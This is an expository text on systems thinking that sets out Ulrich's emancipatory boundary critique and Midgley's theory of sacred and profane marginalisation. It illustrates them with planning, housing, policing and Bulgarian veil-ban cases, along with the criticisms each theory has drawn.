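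## Challenging an expert's boundary without being an expert

Planners can use Ulrich's twelve questions to examine their own boundary judgments, but many won't. The people who have to live with a plan usually know less about its technical side than the planners do. Ulrich argues that they can still challenge it by asking about its boundary judgments instead of disputing its science. An early name for this was the polemical employment of boundary judgments, and he later wrote of "emancipatory" boundary critique. "Polemical" here means that the challenger tries only to show that her opponent is relying on choices he hasn't disclosed, and makes no rival expert claim.

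### The argument in steps

Ulrich's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any claim that a plan will improve things depends on boundary judgments about whose gains and losses count, which effects matter and over what period.
2. Expertise can't settle those judgments by itself. An agronomist can measure a harvest, but her training doesn't tell her whether a gain for some families makes up for a loss to others.
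3. An expert who calls the plan an improvement on the strength of his expertise, without disclosing the boundary judgments, therefore claims more than he has shown.
4. Anyone can expose this by pointing to another boundary that people might choose, under which the plan might look worse.
5. The challenger can put this as a question and admit that it reflects her own concerns. She hasn't said that her boundary is the right one or predicted what the plan will do, so she has nothing to prove.
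6. The expert still has a claim to defend. He has to give reasons for his boundary that people outside his field can weigh, or limit the claim to what he has shown.

*Some difficulties of ecological thinking, considered from a critical systems perspective* (Ulrich, 1993) supports the third step. Ulrich warns that people who assume they have a comprehensive view end up falsely claiming superior knowledge.

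In the fourth step, Ulrich asks only that everyone can see there may be other ways to draw the boundary. Taken literally, this would require a planner to answer for a crop's effect on passing aircraft. The alternative boundary therefore has to be one that somebody could seriously defend, a limit Ulrich doesn't spell out.

The burden in the last step is also lighter than it may sound, because the challenger has shown only that the claim is unproven, not that it is false. If she then says that the government should drop the plan, she is making a practical claim of her own, and the planner can ask her who would lose if nothing changed.

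The management scientists Flood and Jackson (1991) give a stronger version in *Critical Systems Heuristics*. They write that the question leaves planners "floundering", and that experts who keep defending their recommendations by citing their expertise disqualify themselves. This goes too far if it covers everything the expert says. An agronomist can properly cite her field trials to answer a question about harvests, but not to show that the right people will benefit.

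### What Ulrich took from Kant and Habermas

Flood and Jackson trace the idea to Immanuel Kant, who discussed the "polemical employment" of reason in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant had in mind disputes such as the one over God's existence, which he thought could be neither proved nor disproved. If an atheist claims to know that God doesn't exist, a believer may point out that he can't know this, without claiming any knowledge herself.

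Kant's believer uses this defence to protect her own conviction, while Ulrich adapted it for questioning somebody else's plan. Kant thought that no evidence could ever decide whether God exists, so neither side had an advantage. In a dispute over a new crop, evidence can settle a good deal, such as who owns a water pump. The parallel with Kant is therefore close only for the part of a boundary judgment that evidence can't settle, mainly whose interests should count.

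Ulrich's other source is Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that people test a claim by arguing about it until they agree. Their agreement shows the claim to be valid only if they argue under something close to what he called an ideal speech situation, in which everyone has an equal chance to speak and to question, and nobody relies on rank or threats. In 2001 Ulrich listed three obstacles to testing claims this way. People seldom reach a consensus, any consensus they do reach counts only as far as they had equal chances, and even a fair consensus rests on boundary judgments that the participants haven't fully justified.

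Ulrich concluded that people would do better to use discussion only for criticism, not validation. Criticism is much less demanding. To justify a plan, the planner would need to give everybody concerned a fair hearing. To show that he has left somebody out, one villager with one question may be enough, even if he outranks her and speaks better. Ulrich calls this a "symmetry of critical competence". The two remain unequal in knowledge and status, but either can ask what the other is taking for granted.

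Ulrich also gives up the prospect of a justified plan, which Habermas's procedure could in principle produce. Criticism can only find faults in a justification or fail to find any.

### The planner and the villager

Ulrich illustrates the argument with an imagined plan to introduce new crops in the North Rupununi, the region of Guyana where the ECOSENSUS pilot took place. The planner says that local people will benefit from a new way to make a living. A villager applies the question about the beneficiary to this plan, replying that she isn't sure who will have the means and skills to adopt the new method and asking whether the plan might serve only those who do.

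To illustrate the question with invented numbers, suppose that 200 households each earn $1,000 a year. The crop needs irrigation, and the 50 households that own a pump or could borrow the money for one would each gain $600 a year. The new fields would take up wetland where the other 150 households fish, and each of those would lose $40.

| | Households | Change for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
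| Can adopt the crop | 50 | +$600 | +$30,000 |
| Can't adopt it | 150 | −$40 | −$6,000 |
| Everyone | 200 | +$120 on average | +$24,000 |

The planner can say truthfully that average income will rise by 12%. The villager doesn't know any of these figures and doesn't dispute the 12%. But once she has asked her question in front of other people, the planner can't go on treating "the local people" as a single beneficiary. He has several options:

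- He can limit his claim and say that the crop will help households that can irrigate. Three-quarters of the village then know that he isn't talking about them.
- He can say that the other households will gain indirectly, perhaps because the growers will hire them at harvest. This is a prediction, and he now owes evidence for it.
- He can change the plan, for example by adding shared pumps and training.
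- He can say that the total is what matters and that the losses are small. This is a position people can defend, but it is a value judgment, and his knowledge of crops gives it no extra weight.

A planner who had thought about pumps from the start would have a good answer ready, and the villager would have lost nothing by asking.

In Ulrich's second example, on the worldview question, the villager wonders whether local people will want to earn a living this way or will feel that it isn't part of their cultural heritage. This is riskier, because she is guessing what her neighbours want. If she owns fishing boats and wants to keep labour cheap, the appeal to heritage may serve her interests more than theirs. The planner can reasonably suggest asking the neighbours, which would probably be the best outcome of the exchange.

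### Weak and strong questions

Merely being tentative doesn't make a question effective. The villager could have put any of these to the planner:

| Question | What he can reply |
|---|---|
| "Have you really considered everything?" | "No study can do that, but we were very thorough." |
| "Won't this crop ruin the soil in five years?" | "Our soil tests give no reason to think so." |
| "Who can afford a pump, and would you call the plan a success if only they gained?" | He has to say who, and then defend his measure of success. |

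The first question could be asked about any plan. Since it doesn't name anything the planner left out, he can agree with it and carry on. The second is specific, but it shifts the argument to a subject on which he has tests and she has none. She may be right about the soil. If she has watched the same crop fail further up the river, she should say so, but that is evidence, and she has to expect people to examine it.

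In the third question, she names a group that the plan may leave out and ties it to the planner's own word, "success". He can answer the factual part of the question more easily than she can, but he can't answer the part about values by knowing more. He can also tell from the question what would satisfy her, since her objection largely disappears if most families can afford a pump.

Ulrich and Reynolds list four forms that a challenge can take: a suggestion, a doubt, a contradiction and a "what if". The contradiction follows the pattern "if this is the client, we will not accomplish the right thing, because…". The challenger has to supply the reason, so she loses some of the protection that the argument is meant to give her. Asking "What if we counted the families without pumps?" commits her to almost nothing, but the question is easier to dismiss. A villager who has good evidence would do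 better to present that evidence.

### How much a challenger has to know

Pohl (2020) writes in *Emancipatory Boundary Critique*, a short guide that Ulrich reviewed, that an expert is as much a lay person as the non-expert when it comes to underlying assumptions. This is right about the choice of values, but a boundary also depends on where a plan's effects reach, and some people know more about that than others. The farmers in the delta were unlikely to question the dam company if nobody had told them about the silt. The villager has the advantage of living among people who own pumps and people who don't. If the harm came from a pesticide that collects in fish over ten years, she probably wouldn't know there was anything to ask.

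Ulrich can rightly answer that asking a question doesn't require knowledge, but a person who knows nothing about the pesticide can only ask "have you considered everything?". So villagers and experts are equals in defending a boundary judgment once somebody has pointed it out, but much less so in noticing it. To notice it, villagers may need their own independent expert, and somebody has to pay for one.

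However, the professionals don't always know more about causes. Flood and Jackson applied the twelve questions to police strategy on knife carrying in Lambeth, a London borough. The police planned a forum of local agencies, including schools and churches. Flood and Jackson asked who ought to benefit from it and tried the answer "the attacker", whom the planners had largely left out. Young people at two clubs had said they carried knives because they feared attack and because a knife brought status. If the attacker is meant to benefit, the purpose shifts from catching carriers to changing the conditions that lead people to carry knives, such as unemployment and bad housing. Flood and Jackson list the attacker as an expert on those conditions because he has lived in them.

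Flood and Jackson also complain that Ulrich underrates practical know-how. What people ought to do depends partly on what they can do, and at what cost. If the ministry can pay for ten pumps and the village needs 150, the villagers can't get the other 140 just by asking whether that is fair. The planner knows the budget and isn't hiding a value judgment when he mentions it, but he might be if he treats it as fixed when the ministry could change it.

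The wording of the twelve questions is another obstacle. A master's student who had interviewed people about them told Ulrich in 2022 that the interviewees liked the idea but found the questions wordy and inaccessible to those who need to question experts. Ulrich replied that the questions need their length to define each category, and that most people can manage with a short version once they understand it. He would like everyone to get some practice in boundary critique before leaving school. Pohl's advice to prepare concrete questions about the plan at hand, as the villager does, is more immediately useful.

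Ulrich and Reynolds rank the challenge as the most advanced of their four uses of the questions, which seems awkward because people who face an unwilling expert are the least likely to have had any training.

### Questions that cost nothing to ask

A question that takes ten seconds to ask may take a year to answer. If the burden of answering always falls on whoever proposes to act, anyone who opposes acting can delay it by asking more questions.

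The tobacco industry did something close to this for decades. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Cigarettes stayed on sale while the companies kept suggesting that the studies hadn't considered enough, without having to prove that smoking was safe.

Planning disputes produce less clear-cut cases. Neighbourhood groups in Berkeley, California, sued to stop the university from building student housing in People's Park. They argued, among other things, that the university's environmental study should have covered noise from student parties. In 2023 an appeals court agreed. The state legislature then changed the law so that such noise no longer counted, and in 2024 California's supreme court let the project go ahead. The question about scope was reasonable, because people who live near students do hear their parties.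 But it also helped to delay housing that students needed, and an outsider can't tell from the question itself whether the groups cared more about the noise or about stopping the housing.

Ulrich's argument includes no test of a challenger's motives, and it probably shouldn't, since a person with bad motives can still point to a real omission. But the planner can draw on it for two replies to someone who only wants delay.

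The expert can ask the challenger the same boundary questions. A demand for more study is also a practical claim that waiting is better, and waiting has beneficiaries and victims too. When the tobacco companies demanded more research, they left out the people who would fall ill in the meantime. A challenger who won't say who would be harmed by waiting is hiding a boundary judgment of her own.

The planner in Guyana can also answer a question and then proceed. Ulrich asks planners to be open about the gaps in their justification, not to close them all, so the planner doesn't have to satisfy every questioner. Once he has said publicly that 150 households will lose $40 each and why he thinks the plan is worthwhile, a legitimate body can decide. If someone asks the same question a third time, he can point to his answer.

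The second reply works well for questions about whose losses count but less well for disputes about whether an effect exists, because a planner can't disclose the size of a loss he hasn't measured. The tobacco dispute was mainly about whether an effect existed, and settling it took medical evidence.

### When the powerful don't answer

Flood and Jackson ask why the involved should bother to take account of people who are merely affected. They call Ulrich's recommendations "ultimately somewhat utopian" because he doesn't say which group has both the power and the will to make planners listen. In their own case, for example, they asked inner London's education authority whether they could discuss knives with schoolchildren. The authority refused, and they had no argument that could make it agree.

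Flood and Jackson also distinguish open coercion from the kind that is built into organisations and society, and think Ulrich's approach can deal only with the first. The villager's question reveals that the plan serves 50 households, but not how those households came to own the pumps or why the ministry thinks of them when it pictures a farmer. They accept that Ulrich's questions may point towards such conditions, but his framework doesn't explain how those conditions arose.

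The French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault had related doubts about Habermas. In a 1984 interview he called it utopian to imagine communication free of constraint and coercion. In his view power can interfere with discussion from outside, but it also shapes what people accept as knowledge and whom they take seriously. This objection doesn't apply directly to Ulrich, since he doesn't assume that people argue on equal terms. But he does assume that listeners will recognise a good question. If they have learned to treat villagers as backward, a villager's doubt about the new crop may only confirm their opinion. And the villager may never voice it, much as the ECOSENSUS respondents said little about legitimacy.

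Ulrich's main reply is that the challenge doesn't depend on the planner's goodwill, because other people hear it too. The challenger makes the hidden boundary judgment visible "to everyone (also publicly)", as Ulrich put it in 2001. If a planner ignores the question about pumps at a village meeting, the villagers still see him ignore it, and a journalist or a member of parliament may want to know why.

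This is a good reply when the public is reasonably independent of the plan. In Lambeth, though, most residents stood to gain from a crackdown on knives, and many would have thought it absurd to count attackers among the beneficiaries. When the public shares the planner's boundary, the people left out have to persuade those who benefit from their exclusion. Exposing the boundary also doesn't always hurt the planner. A ministry can thank the villager for raising an important point, print it in an appendix and distribute the seeds anyway.

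Ulrich conceded some of this in 2022, in answer to a reader who favoured making irresponsible behaviour expensive. He wrote that he concentrates on argument but that other means are "much needed, unfortunately", and that some irresponsible parties only listen when they stand to lose enough. He added that using pressure also requires a source of legitimacy. The villagers, for example, could better justify refusing to give up the wetland if they had first asked the planner in public what would happen to the families without pumps, and he had declined to say.

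## Finding out whom and what a boundary marginalises

Once the villager has asked who can afford a pump, everybody knows about the households without one. If the ministry still leaves them out, ignorance can't be the reason. Since the early 1990s, Gerald Midgley has been trying to explain why such exclusions last. He published papers titled *The sacred and profane in critical systems thinking* in 1991 and 1992. He argues that people stabilise a conflict over a boundary by giving the disputed people or things a special status, either very low or very high. Everyday routines then keep that status in place.

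### How a conflict over a boundary settles

Midgley starts with two groups that care about the same issue but draw different boundaries around it. He calls the narrower boundary primary and the wider one secondary. Each boundary goes with an ethic, which he defines as values in purposeful action. Whatever lies between the two boundaries is marginal, because only one group takes it into account.

Midgley found that many of these conflicts go on for years or even generations without either side winning or the two compromising. He noticed that people give the marginal group or issue a special status, which he called "sacred" or "profane" to stress how powerful such judgments are. If they treat it as profane, meaning worthless or disreputable, they have a reason to act on the narrow boundary and ignore the wider one. If they treat it as sacred, meaning specially valuable, they have a reason to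 act on the wider boundary. People rarely all agree on the status, but one view usually dominates.

Midgley borrowed these terms from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and doesn't use them only in a religious sense. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), Douglas argued that people tend to see things as dirty or dangerous when they don't fit the accepted categories. A marginal group is likely to be seen this way because it is neither fully inside the boundary nor fully outside it. Midgley's "profane" is also harsher than that of the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who used the word to mean the ordinary.

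Midgley uses "ritual" to mean behaviour with stereotyped elements that symbolically express wider social concerns, though the behaviour may also be useful. A ritual may show an analyst where people have placed the sacred and the profane, and so where there is a conflict.

In Midgley's diagram of the theory, one ellipse sits inside another. A peak on each represents its ethic, and an explosion marks where the two ethics collide. The ring between the ellipses holds the marginal people and issues. If people treat them as profane, attention goes to the inner ellipse, and if people treat them as sacred, it goes to the outer one. Ritual helps to keep this arrangement stable.

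### A firm and the people it doesn't employ

Midgley's main example is a firm whose owners want to treat their employees well and pay them decently, but don't think they owe anything to unemployed people who live nearby. Local activists think the firm shares responsibility for unemployment, so they draw a wider boundary than the owners do, and the unemployed fall between the two.

Some people call the unemployed scroungers who waste taxpayers' money, which makes it easier for the owners to say that unemployment is none of their business. Some activists see them as the vanguard of a new political movement. Midgley has experienced both attitudes. While unemployed for three years in the early 1980s, he had to sign a register at the unemployment office every week. This showed that he was available for work, but he also describes it as ritual humiliation. At around that age he also handed out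 leaflets outside such offices to recruit people to a political party. He now thinks he was treating the unemployed as sacred, which is kinder than calling them scroungers but still values them for what they can do for somebody else's cause.

Midgley thinks the conflict persists because Western societies want to keep two ideas. One is that an employer is responsible only for its own employees. If firms had to provide for everybody in their area, he argues, they couldn't control their competitiveness and capitalism would collapse. The other is that all citizens have equal value, which nobody could go on claiming if society let the unemployed starve. Keeping the unemployed in the margin preserves both ideas, so he expects a change of heart at one firm to make little difference.

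A boundary can also marginalise the firm's natural surroundings. Suppose the owners and the activists agree to expand the factory and create 50 jobs, and nobody mentions that the new building will cover a wetland. Midgley warns that even a fairly diverse group can agree on a boundary because its members all disregard the same thing, such as the non-human environment. He therefore doubts that agreement among the people concerned is enough to justify a boundary. He advises the analyst to bring in outsiders sometimes, and he counts as a stakeholder anyone who can offer a new perspective on how insiders see the situation.

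### Housing services for older people

*The theory and practice of boundary critique* (1998) describes a British housing project in which Midgley, Isaac Munlo and Mandy Brown applied the theory. Officials assess each older person's needs before providing housing services. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that funds social research, wanted to know how planners could combine information from these assessments and use it in housing policy.

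The team had 18 months and began with interviews in two areas. They asked each person who else was involved or affected, and who might see things differently, then interviewed those people. They stopped after 131 interviews, when nobody brought up new names.

After about 20 interviews, the team had found that assessors weren't recording needs that the available money couldn't meet, and that legislation prevented them from changing this. Suppose 100 older people need a ground-floor flat and the council can provide 30. If assessors record only those 30, the combined figures will show that every need was met, when the council met only 30% of them. Better use of this information would have made the false picture more convincing to policymakers. The team took the problem to its advisory group, which agreed to widen the second phase to cover assessment and planning as well as information.

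The assessment form hid the unmet needs much as a ritual would, although Midgley doesn't call it one. The case is a weaker example of profane status than it looks, because law and budgets caused the omission, which needn't involve contempt. In the interviews, however, there was evidence that a minority of professionals resisted hearing older people's views.

One area then dropped out after staff changes. In the other, the housing and social services departments insisted that only their own managers attend the workshop on the findings, because they feared bad publicity. The team accepted this. At the workshop, one member presented the results, another watched for emotional clashes, and the third spoke up for people who weren't there.

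Later the team held separate workshops so that older people and others could talk in confidence. It asked each group to imagine that all housing for older people had vanished and to say what should replace it. The ideas had to be technically feasible, sustainable and open to later change. The groups produced three lists with only a handful of disagreements. The managers then designed an organisation to provide what the lists described, and had to check their design against every item.

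Richard Ormerod, an operational researcher, objected that the reason for keeping older people out of the first workshop no longer applied, so they should have helped design the organisation. Midgley replied that the arrangement was a reasonable compromise, because older people had set the standard before the managers started, and the managers took more care to meet it than he had expected. But the managers still judged whether their own design met other people's wishes.

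A group of Venezuelan systems thinkers objects to such compromises in general. They argue that accommodations reconcile people to existing social structures, and prefer perpetual critique. In *Accommodation and critique*, Smith and Midgley (2024) reply that critique without accommodation leads to no improvement, though they accept that a project which puts accommodation first may change less than it should. In the housing project, the managers' cooperation was presumably worth some loss of influence for older people, since the managers would have to carry out any changes.

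From the start, the team expected professionals to treat clients' views as profane, and it chose its methods to prevent this. The project is therefore an example of how to use the theory rather than a test of it, because it can't show what would have happened to older people's views without those precautions.

### Bulgaria's ban on face veils

*The rules we live by*, a study of Bulgaria's 2016 face-veil ban, comes closer to investigating how a group becomes marginal. The law banned everyone from covering the mouth, ears and forehead, except for health conditions, but only a small minority of Muslim women regularly covered them. The researcher held 35 discussions with Muslims in Bulgaria in 2018 and found four perspectives.

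| Perspective | View of the ban | Main concern | View of veiled women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitists | For | National identity and security | A danger, linked to the Roma minority and foreign influence |
| Paternalists | For | Women's freedom | Victims with little will of their own |
| Anti-securitists | Against | Citizens' freedoms and the state's duties to them | Mostly acceptable, but some blamed veiled Roma women |
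| Humanists | Against | Freedom of peaceful religious expression | People to admire, or ordinary citizens |

All the veiled women in the study took the humanist view. The anti-securitists are the most surprising group, because they accused politicians of exploiting people's feelings, yet some of them said that Roma women were illiterate, took Saudi charity and veiled for the wrong reasons. People can evidently oppose a law that stigmatises a group and still share the stigma.

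The researcher concluded that this pattern didn't exist in the same form before the ban. There had been general hostility to Islam, but politicians and the media didn't discuss the veil until 2016, so in law the women were invisible rather than profane. The ban made them liable to fines, with officials and judges to enforce it. The United Patriots, the nationalist party that campaigned for the ban, gained votes and moved from the margins of politics towards the centre. Making one marginal group profane can therefore improve the position of another.

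The study compares the conversions to Islam with Evangelical ones about ten years earlier, when foreign-backed preachers went into the same Roma communities, made converts and built churches, and nobody treated this as a threat. Some of the men the police later arrested for extremism were builders working on an Evangelical church, and the work stopped until their release.

This is good evidence that people blamed some converts and not others, but weaker evidence about the law's effect, because the researcher held the discussions two years after the ban and had no matching set from before it. The campaign came before the law and drew on much older prejudice against the Roma and memories of Ottoman rule, so it may have had more effect than the law. The researcher acknowledges that a longer study might have found other perspectives. All the participants were Muslims, so the four perspectives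 can't represent Bulgarian opinion as a whole.

The study adds two refinements from Douglas's later work. She compared the treatment of witches, whom people blamed for misfortune, with that of lepers, whom they pitied and shut away in colonies. The securitists blame the women and the paternalists pity them, and either attitude can justify leaving them out of the discussion. The researcher also proposes degrees of profanity, because disapproval is milder than a fine and a fine is milder than prison, but admits that a single scale is still crude.

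### Groups that stigmatise each other

Sometimes two groups look down on each other, with no third party in the margin. Maurice Yolles, another systems theorist, modelled this as two overlapping circles, and Midgley adapted the model. His example is a health service and a council's social services department, which both provide equipment and home adaptations for disabled people.

Suppose a woman needs a stairlift before she can leave hospital. The hospital wants the bed for the next patient, while the council wants to know whether she will manage at home. Each treats its own concern as sacred. The hospital staff start to call the council obstructive, and the council staff call the hospital reckless. They have to keep working together, because neither can get the woman home without the other.

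If one side has more power, it may set the agenda, withhold information or ignore the other. The weaker side may respond with sabotage, which gives the stronger side a reason to tighten control. Rituals then form around the struggle. Here, the council might insist on repeating every hospital assessment, whether or not it learns anything. Yolles used the model to analyse a long strike at the Liverpool docks.

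Stepping in is probably easier before the two sides despise each other. Midgley and Pinzon (2011), in *Boundary critique and its implications for conflict prevention*, recommend helping people discuss their differences, especially in values, before a conflict arises. They also recommend shared governance, with fair procedures for making decisions when people disagree. The hospital and the council could settle in advance who decides about a stairlift when they disagree.

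### Looking for marginalisation step by step

An analyst could turn the theory into a procedure like this:

1. Find a disagreement and ask each side what it values, then what it includes. Midgley starts with values because people who start with boundaries tend to get stuck on the familiar ones.
2. List the people and issues that one side includes and the other leaves out.
3. Record how each side talks about them and treats them.
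4. Look for routines that repeat this treatment, such as forms, queues, meetings and checks.
5. Ask what would become impossible if everybody fully included the marginal group, and what would become embarrassing if everybody fully excluded it.
6. If all sides agree on the boundary, ask an outsider what they are missing.

Leaving a group out doesn't by itself show that anyone regards it as profane. The dam company's model left out the farmers in the sinking delta, but perhaps only because nobody had thought about silt. The analyst needs signs that people devalue the group, and each sign may have an innocent explanation.

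| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Officials answer questions about the exclusion with contempt or pity | One rude official | Look for the same language in official documents |
| The group's evidence counts for less than other people's | The evidence is weaker | Present the same facts without naming who supplied them |
| A general rule affects only this group | The group's conduct causes a distinct problem | Find a similar group that the authorities leave alone |
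| A procedure is more humiliating than it needs to be | Lack of money or staff | Offer a more respectful procedure at the same cost |
| Forms have no place for the group's needs | Nobody thought of it | Point it out and see whether anyone adds one |

In Bulgaria, the language check finds the phrase "alien Islamic forms" in the official reasons for a bill that preceded the ban, although the law itself didn't mention religion. The Evangelical converts are the comparison in the third row.

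A project in Manchester shows what an analyst might do next. Three voluntary organisations had asked Midgley and two colleagues for help with children under 16 who were living on the streets, about 2,000 of them in one year. No agency had a legal duty to deal with them. The team interviewed the children before approaching the professionals, and some of the children said the police had abused them. At a workshop with the police, the team handed out three pages of the children's comments, favourable and unfavourable. After a silence, one participant said he knew who was responsible for one of the incidents. Within an hour the group had five ideas for putting things right.

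The children also planned services with the same methods as the professionals. One colleague had suggested plays or art, but Midgley feared that the adults would call the results very nice and then use their own plan. The children's designs were more detailed.

Analysts can also make themselves sacred by speaking as experts whom nobody may question. In the housing project, the team discussed its methods in front of the managers, joked about the jargon and then explained everything in plain English. When the team presented a standard model of organisation, the managers turned the diagram on its side so that clients were at the top and no function ranked above another.

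### What the theory adds and where it is weak

Ulrich asks who will be the witness for the affected, and Midgley's theory helps explain why that witness may have no effect. If the listeners regard the group as profane, a better argument may not help much, and the analyst may have to change who speaks first or how officials meet the people they are discussing. The theory also applies to things that cannot speak, such as a wetland or a subject that nobody raises.

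Excluding a group can be just. Midgley accepts that if a small minority insisted on a right to steal, others would have to limit its freedom. We can use the theory to explain how people keep a group out, but deciding whether they should takes a separate argument.

Bruce Charlton complained in 1993 that Midgley doesn't explain the social mechanism that produces marginalisation. He suggested drawing on Luhmann, who thought that other institutions, much like the law, respond only to messages in their own terms. Midgley agrees that a social theory might explain why successful local projects rarely lead to wider change. But he thinks such theories take a lifetime to work out and disagree on major points, so he prefers to draw on several. As a result, his own theory is easy to use but explains rather little.

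It can also be hard to say which boundary is the primary one. At the firm this is easy, because the activists include everyone the owners include and more. In the Bulgarian case, the researcher describes the securitists as having the narrowest boundary because they consider the fewest stakeholders. But securitists also consider foreign governments and national history, which a humanist may think irrelevant. The boundaries overlap, so the analyst has to decide what to count before calling one of them wider. Midgley says the analyst also has to choose whether to study a family, an organisation or a whole society, and this choice may determine who appears marginal.

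People in a situation don't have equal influence over how its boundaries are drawn. In *Toward a critical study of boundaries in and around organizations*, Dobusch and colleagues (2025) suggest that the ability to work on boundaries effectively may be a privilege that only some people have. An analyst who bases her description on whoever is easiest to interview may mistake the dominant group's boundary for the natural one.

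A more serious problem is that almost any observation seems to fit the model. If people despise a marginal group, it is profane, and if they admire it, it is sacred. If they disagree, Midgley expects that, and if there is no conflict, a consensus may be hiding one. He taught the model to nursing students, who surprised him by applying it to relations between professions, between men and women, and between people with dementia and their neighbours. That shows the model is useful for starting a discussion, but a model that fits so many relationships may not rule much out.

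Midgley makes a causal claim when he says that sacred or profane status stabilises the conflict, even if he offers the model as an aid to intervention rather than as a sociological law. His own example suggests a rival explanation. If a firm can't afford to support everybody in its area, cost alone could keep the unemployed outside its boundary, and talk of scroungers might only be an excuse added afterwards. The two explanations could be tested, for example, after a large factory closes, when people may sympathise with the workers who lost their jobs and stop blaming them for being unemployed. If Midgley is right, other local firms should then find it harder to say that the unemployed are none of their business. If they say so as easily as before, stigma wasn't what kept the unemployed outside the boundary.

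## Judging whether a boundary critique has worked

Ulrich judges any claim by the difference it makes in practice, a standard he takes from the American philosopher Charles Peirce. It seems fair to judge boundary critique the same way. The organisers of a workshop might call it a success even if the company answered all twelve questions and then kept sending its lorries down the same road as before.

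### Four tests for a reviewer

Ulrich asks people doing boundary critique to bring boundary judgments to light, work out their practical and ethical implications, find alternatives, seek mutual understanding with everyone concerned, and challenge those who won't examine their own assumptions. He doesn't explain how to check whether somebody has done this well, but a reviewer could build four tests from these tasks.

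| Test | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone state alternatives? | Another boundary that somebody would defend, with the results worked out under it | A sentence admitting that other views exist |
| Did affected people speak for themselves? | Their own words, and a chance to correct the report | A consultant's account of what residents probably think |
| Did any boundary change? | A new item in the measure of improvement, or a different decision | A longer list of stakeholders |
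| Did anyone record each remaining exclusion and the reason for it? | A reason that an outsider could dispute, and the name of whoever decided | "Out of scope" |

The HomeSound team, which planned microphones for the homes of frail elderly people, would do well on alternatives because it drew six maps, and on change because it made autonomy a primary aim. But no elderly person contributed to the maps. Midgley's housing project did better on that point because older people helped write the list of what housing should provide.

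Whether the boundary changed is the hardest test to interpret. A planner who has already considered households without pumps may listen to the villager and rightly change nothing. A boundary can also change for the worse, for instance if a company responds to critics by no longer counting injuries. If the boundary hasn't changed, the reviewer should read the recorded reasons for keeping it before calling the critique a failure.

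A decision can pass all four tests and still harm people. Suppose the chemical company compares the site fence with the whole route, listens to the family at the bend and adds road deaths to its measure. It also records that it left out river spills because it thinks each lorry carries too little to harm the fish. It may then decide that the savings justify 0.02 extra deaths a year, which leaves the family at risk.

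### Choosing whom to ask

Ulrich concedes that deciding whom to consult is itself a boundary judgment that needs critique. He adds only that the earlier steps should give a tentative basis for it. The chemical company might invite everyone who lives within 200 metres of the route, but somebody has to choose that distance. If the company asks a panel to choose it, somebody has to choose the panel.

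Midgley's housing team let interviewees suggest other people to interview. This works for people who know one another, but it could miss a whole group that has no contact with the rest.

A reviewer can roughly estimate the gap with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the parish council lists 40 people and organisations along the route, and someone else, working separately from crash records and newspaper reports, lists 30. If 24 names appear on both lists, the council found 24 of the other list's 30 names, or 80%. Its 40 names are then probably about 80% of the total, so the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 46 names, so about four are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if both lists tend to omit the same people, which is likely. It also can't account for people nobody yet knows to be at risk.

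None of this ends the regress of questioning boundaries. Smith and Midgley cite Ulrich, who observed that critique without boundaries would never end, and Jackson, who argued that the need to act limits how much truth-seeking is enough. So the company has to stop at some point without proof that it asked everyone. It can still record where it stopped and let anyone it missed reopen the question.

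### If no boundary is right

A manager accused of ignoring the road might reply that, according to Ulrich himself, no boundary is objectively right. He could then ask why he should prefer the critic's boundary to his own.

A critic can show that another person's figure is partial even if her own boundary is wrong. It is harder to explain why that person should care.

Habermas held that people who make a moral claim should argue that it is valid for everyone. According to Smith and Midgley, Ulrich softened this by saying that a moral claim could count as universal if everyone who made the same boundary judgment would agree with it. Midgley abandons universality because he thinks it extremely unlikely that everyone would make the same boundary judgment.

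This shows how little Ulrich's condition achieves here, though it isn't quite a refutation, since the condition covers only what people would accept *if* they shared the boundary. Perhaps everyone who counts road deaths would agree that the company should keep the chemical on site, but that gives a manager who doesn't count them no reason to start.

Ulrich therefore uses boundary critique to show how each claim is partial, and leaves democratic institutions to decide which boundary to act on. In his view, only a legitimate decision-making process, not a method or theory, can justify a decision's effects on people.

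Refusing to make the choice at all also creates a problem. The Venezuelan systems thinkers who prefer perpetual critique, among them Ramsés Fuenmayor, set out several interpretations of what universities do in their country, and preferred the one in which universities absorb people who would otherwise become revolutionaries. Smith and Midgley object that under the group's philosophy every account is one interpretation among others, so nothing in it supports this preference. Ulrich can at least say where a preference should get its authority.

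Ulrich's answer is weakest where no suitable procedure exists. If no law makes the company consult anyone about its lorries, then by Ulrich's standard nobody has justified its boundary, but the company can still send the lorries out. The lack of a procedure therefore benefits whoever can act alone. The critic can argue that the company has no right to call its plan justified, and she can campaign for a body that could decide. Midgley, who defines coercion as the "closure of debate", thinks that projects meant to free people from it should include political action and campaigning.

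An existing procedure may also have the wrong boundary. A town council could vote, after a fair and open debate, to send the lorries through the next town, whose residents have no vote. Deciding who can vote is another boundary judgment, so the council's procedure doesn't end the regress as it was supposed to.

The procedure partly worked in a South African case. Hutcheson, Morton and Blair describe a study in which Luckett used Ulrich's questions to explore views on quality assurance in the country's universities. Her findings influenced the final design of the policy, but she was cautious about how far the questions had dealt with power and control.

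### Criticism and agreement

A critic who wants a company to change its route needs people inside it to cooperate. If she keeps questioning their motives, they may stop coming to meetings. If she settles for what they will accept, she may get only a slightly quieter delivery schedule.

Fuenmayor thinks accommodations inherently fail in this second way, because people who want a large change have to give way to powerful people who take the present order for granted. To explain why critique should never stop, his group borrowed the systems writer Geoffrey Vickers's image of a lobster in a trap. People who see how society has shaped their thinking can escape one trap, but they crawl into another, so they have to stay alert. Jackson replied in 1992 that this position paralyses action, because people who disagree and refuse to coerce one another can only move forward through accommodations.

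Smith and Midgley draw on the British philosopher Gillian Rose to try to get past the dispute. Rose used the term "broken middle" for the space between two ideas that seem opposed but depend on each other. Her main example is law and ethics. No legislature can foresee every case, so people who believe the law is perfectly ethical will overlook the injustices it causes. People who dismiss law as one more exercise of power lose a means of resisting the powerful. Rose wanted people to keep revising the law in light of its failures and to aim for justice that is good enough.

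Smith and Midgley treat critique and accommodation as a pair. An accommodation makes some actions possible and rules out others that would undermine it. Critique opens new possibilities but weakens people's commitment to what they have agreed. Either can lead to large changes or keep things as they are, depending on what people use it for.

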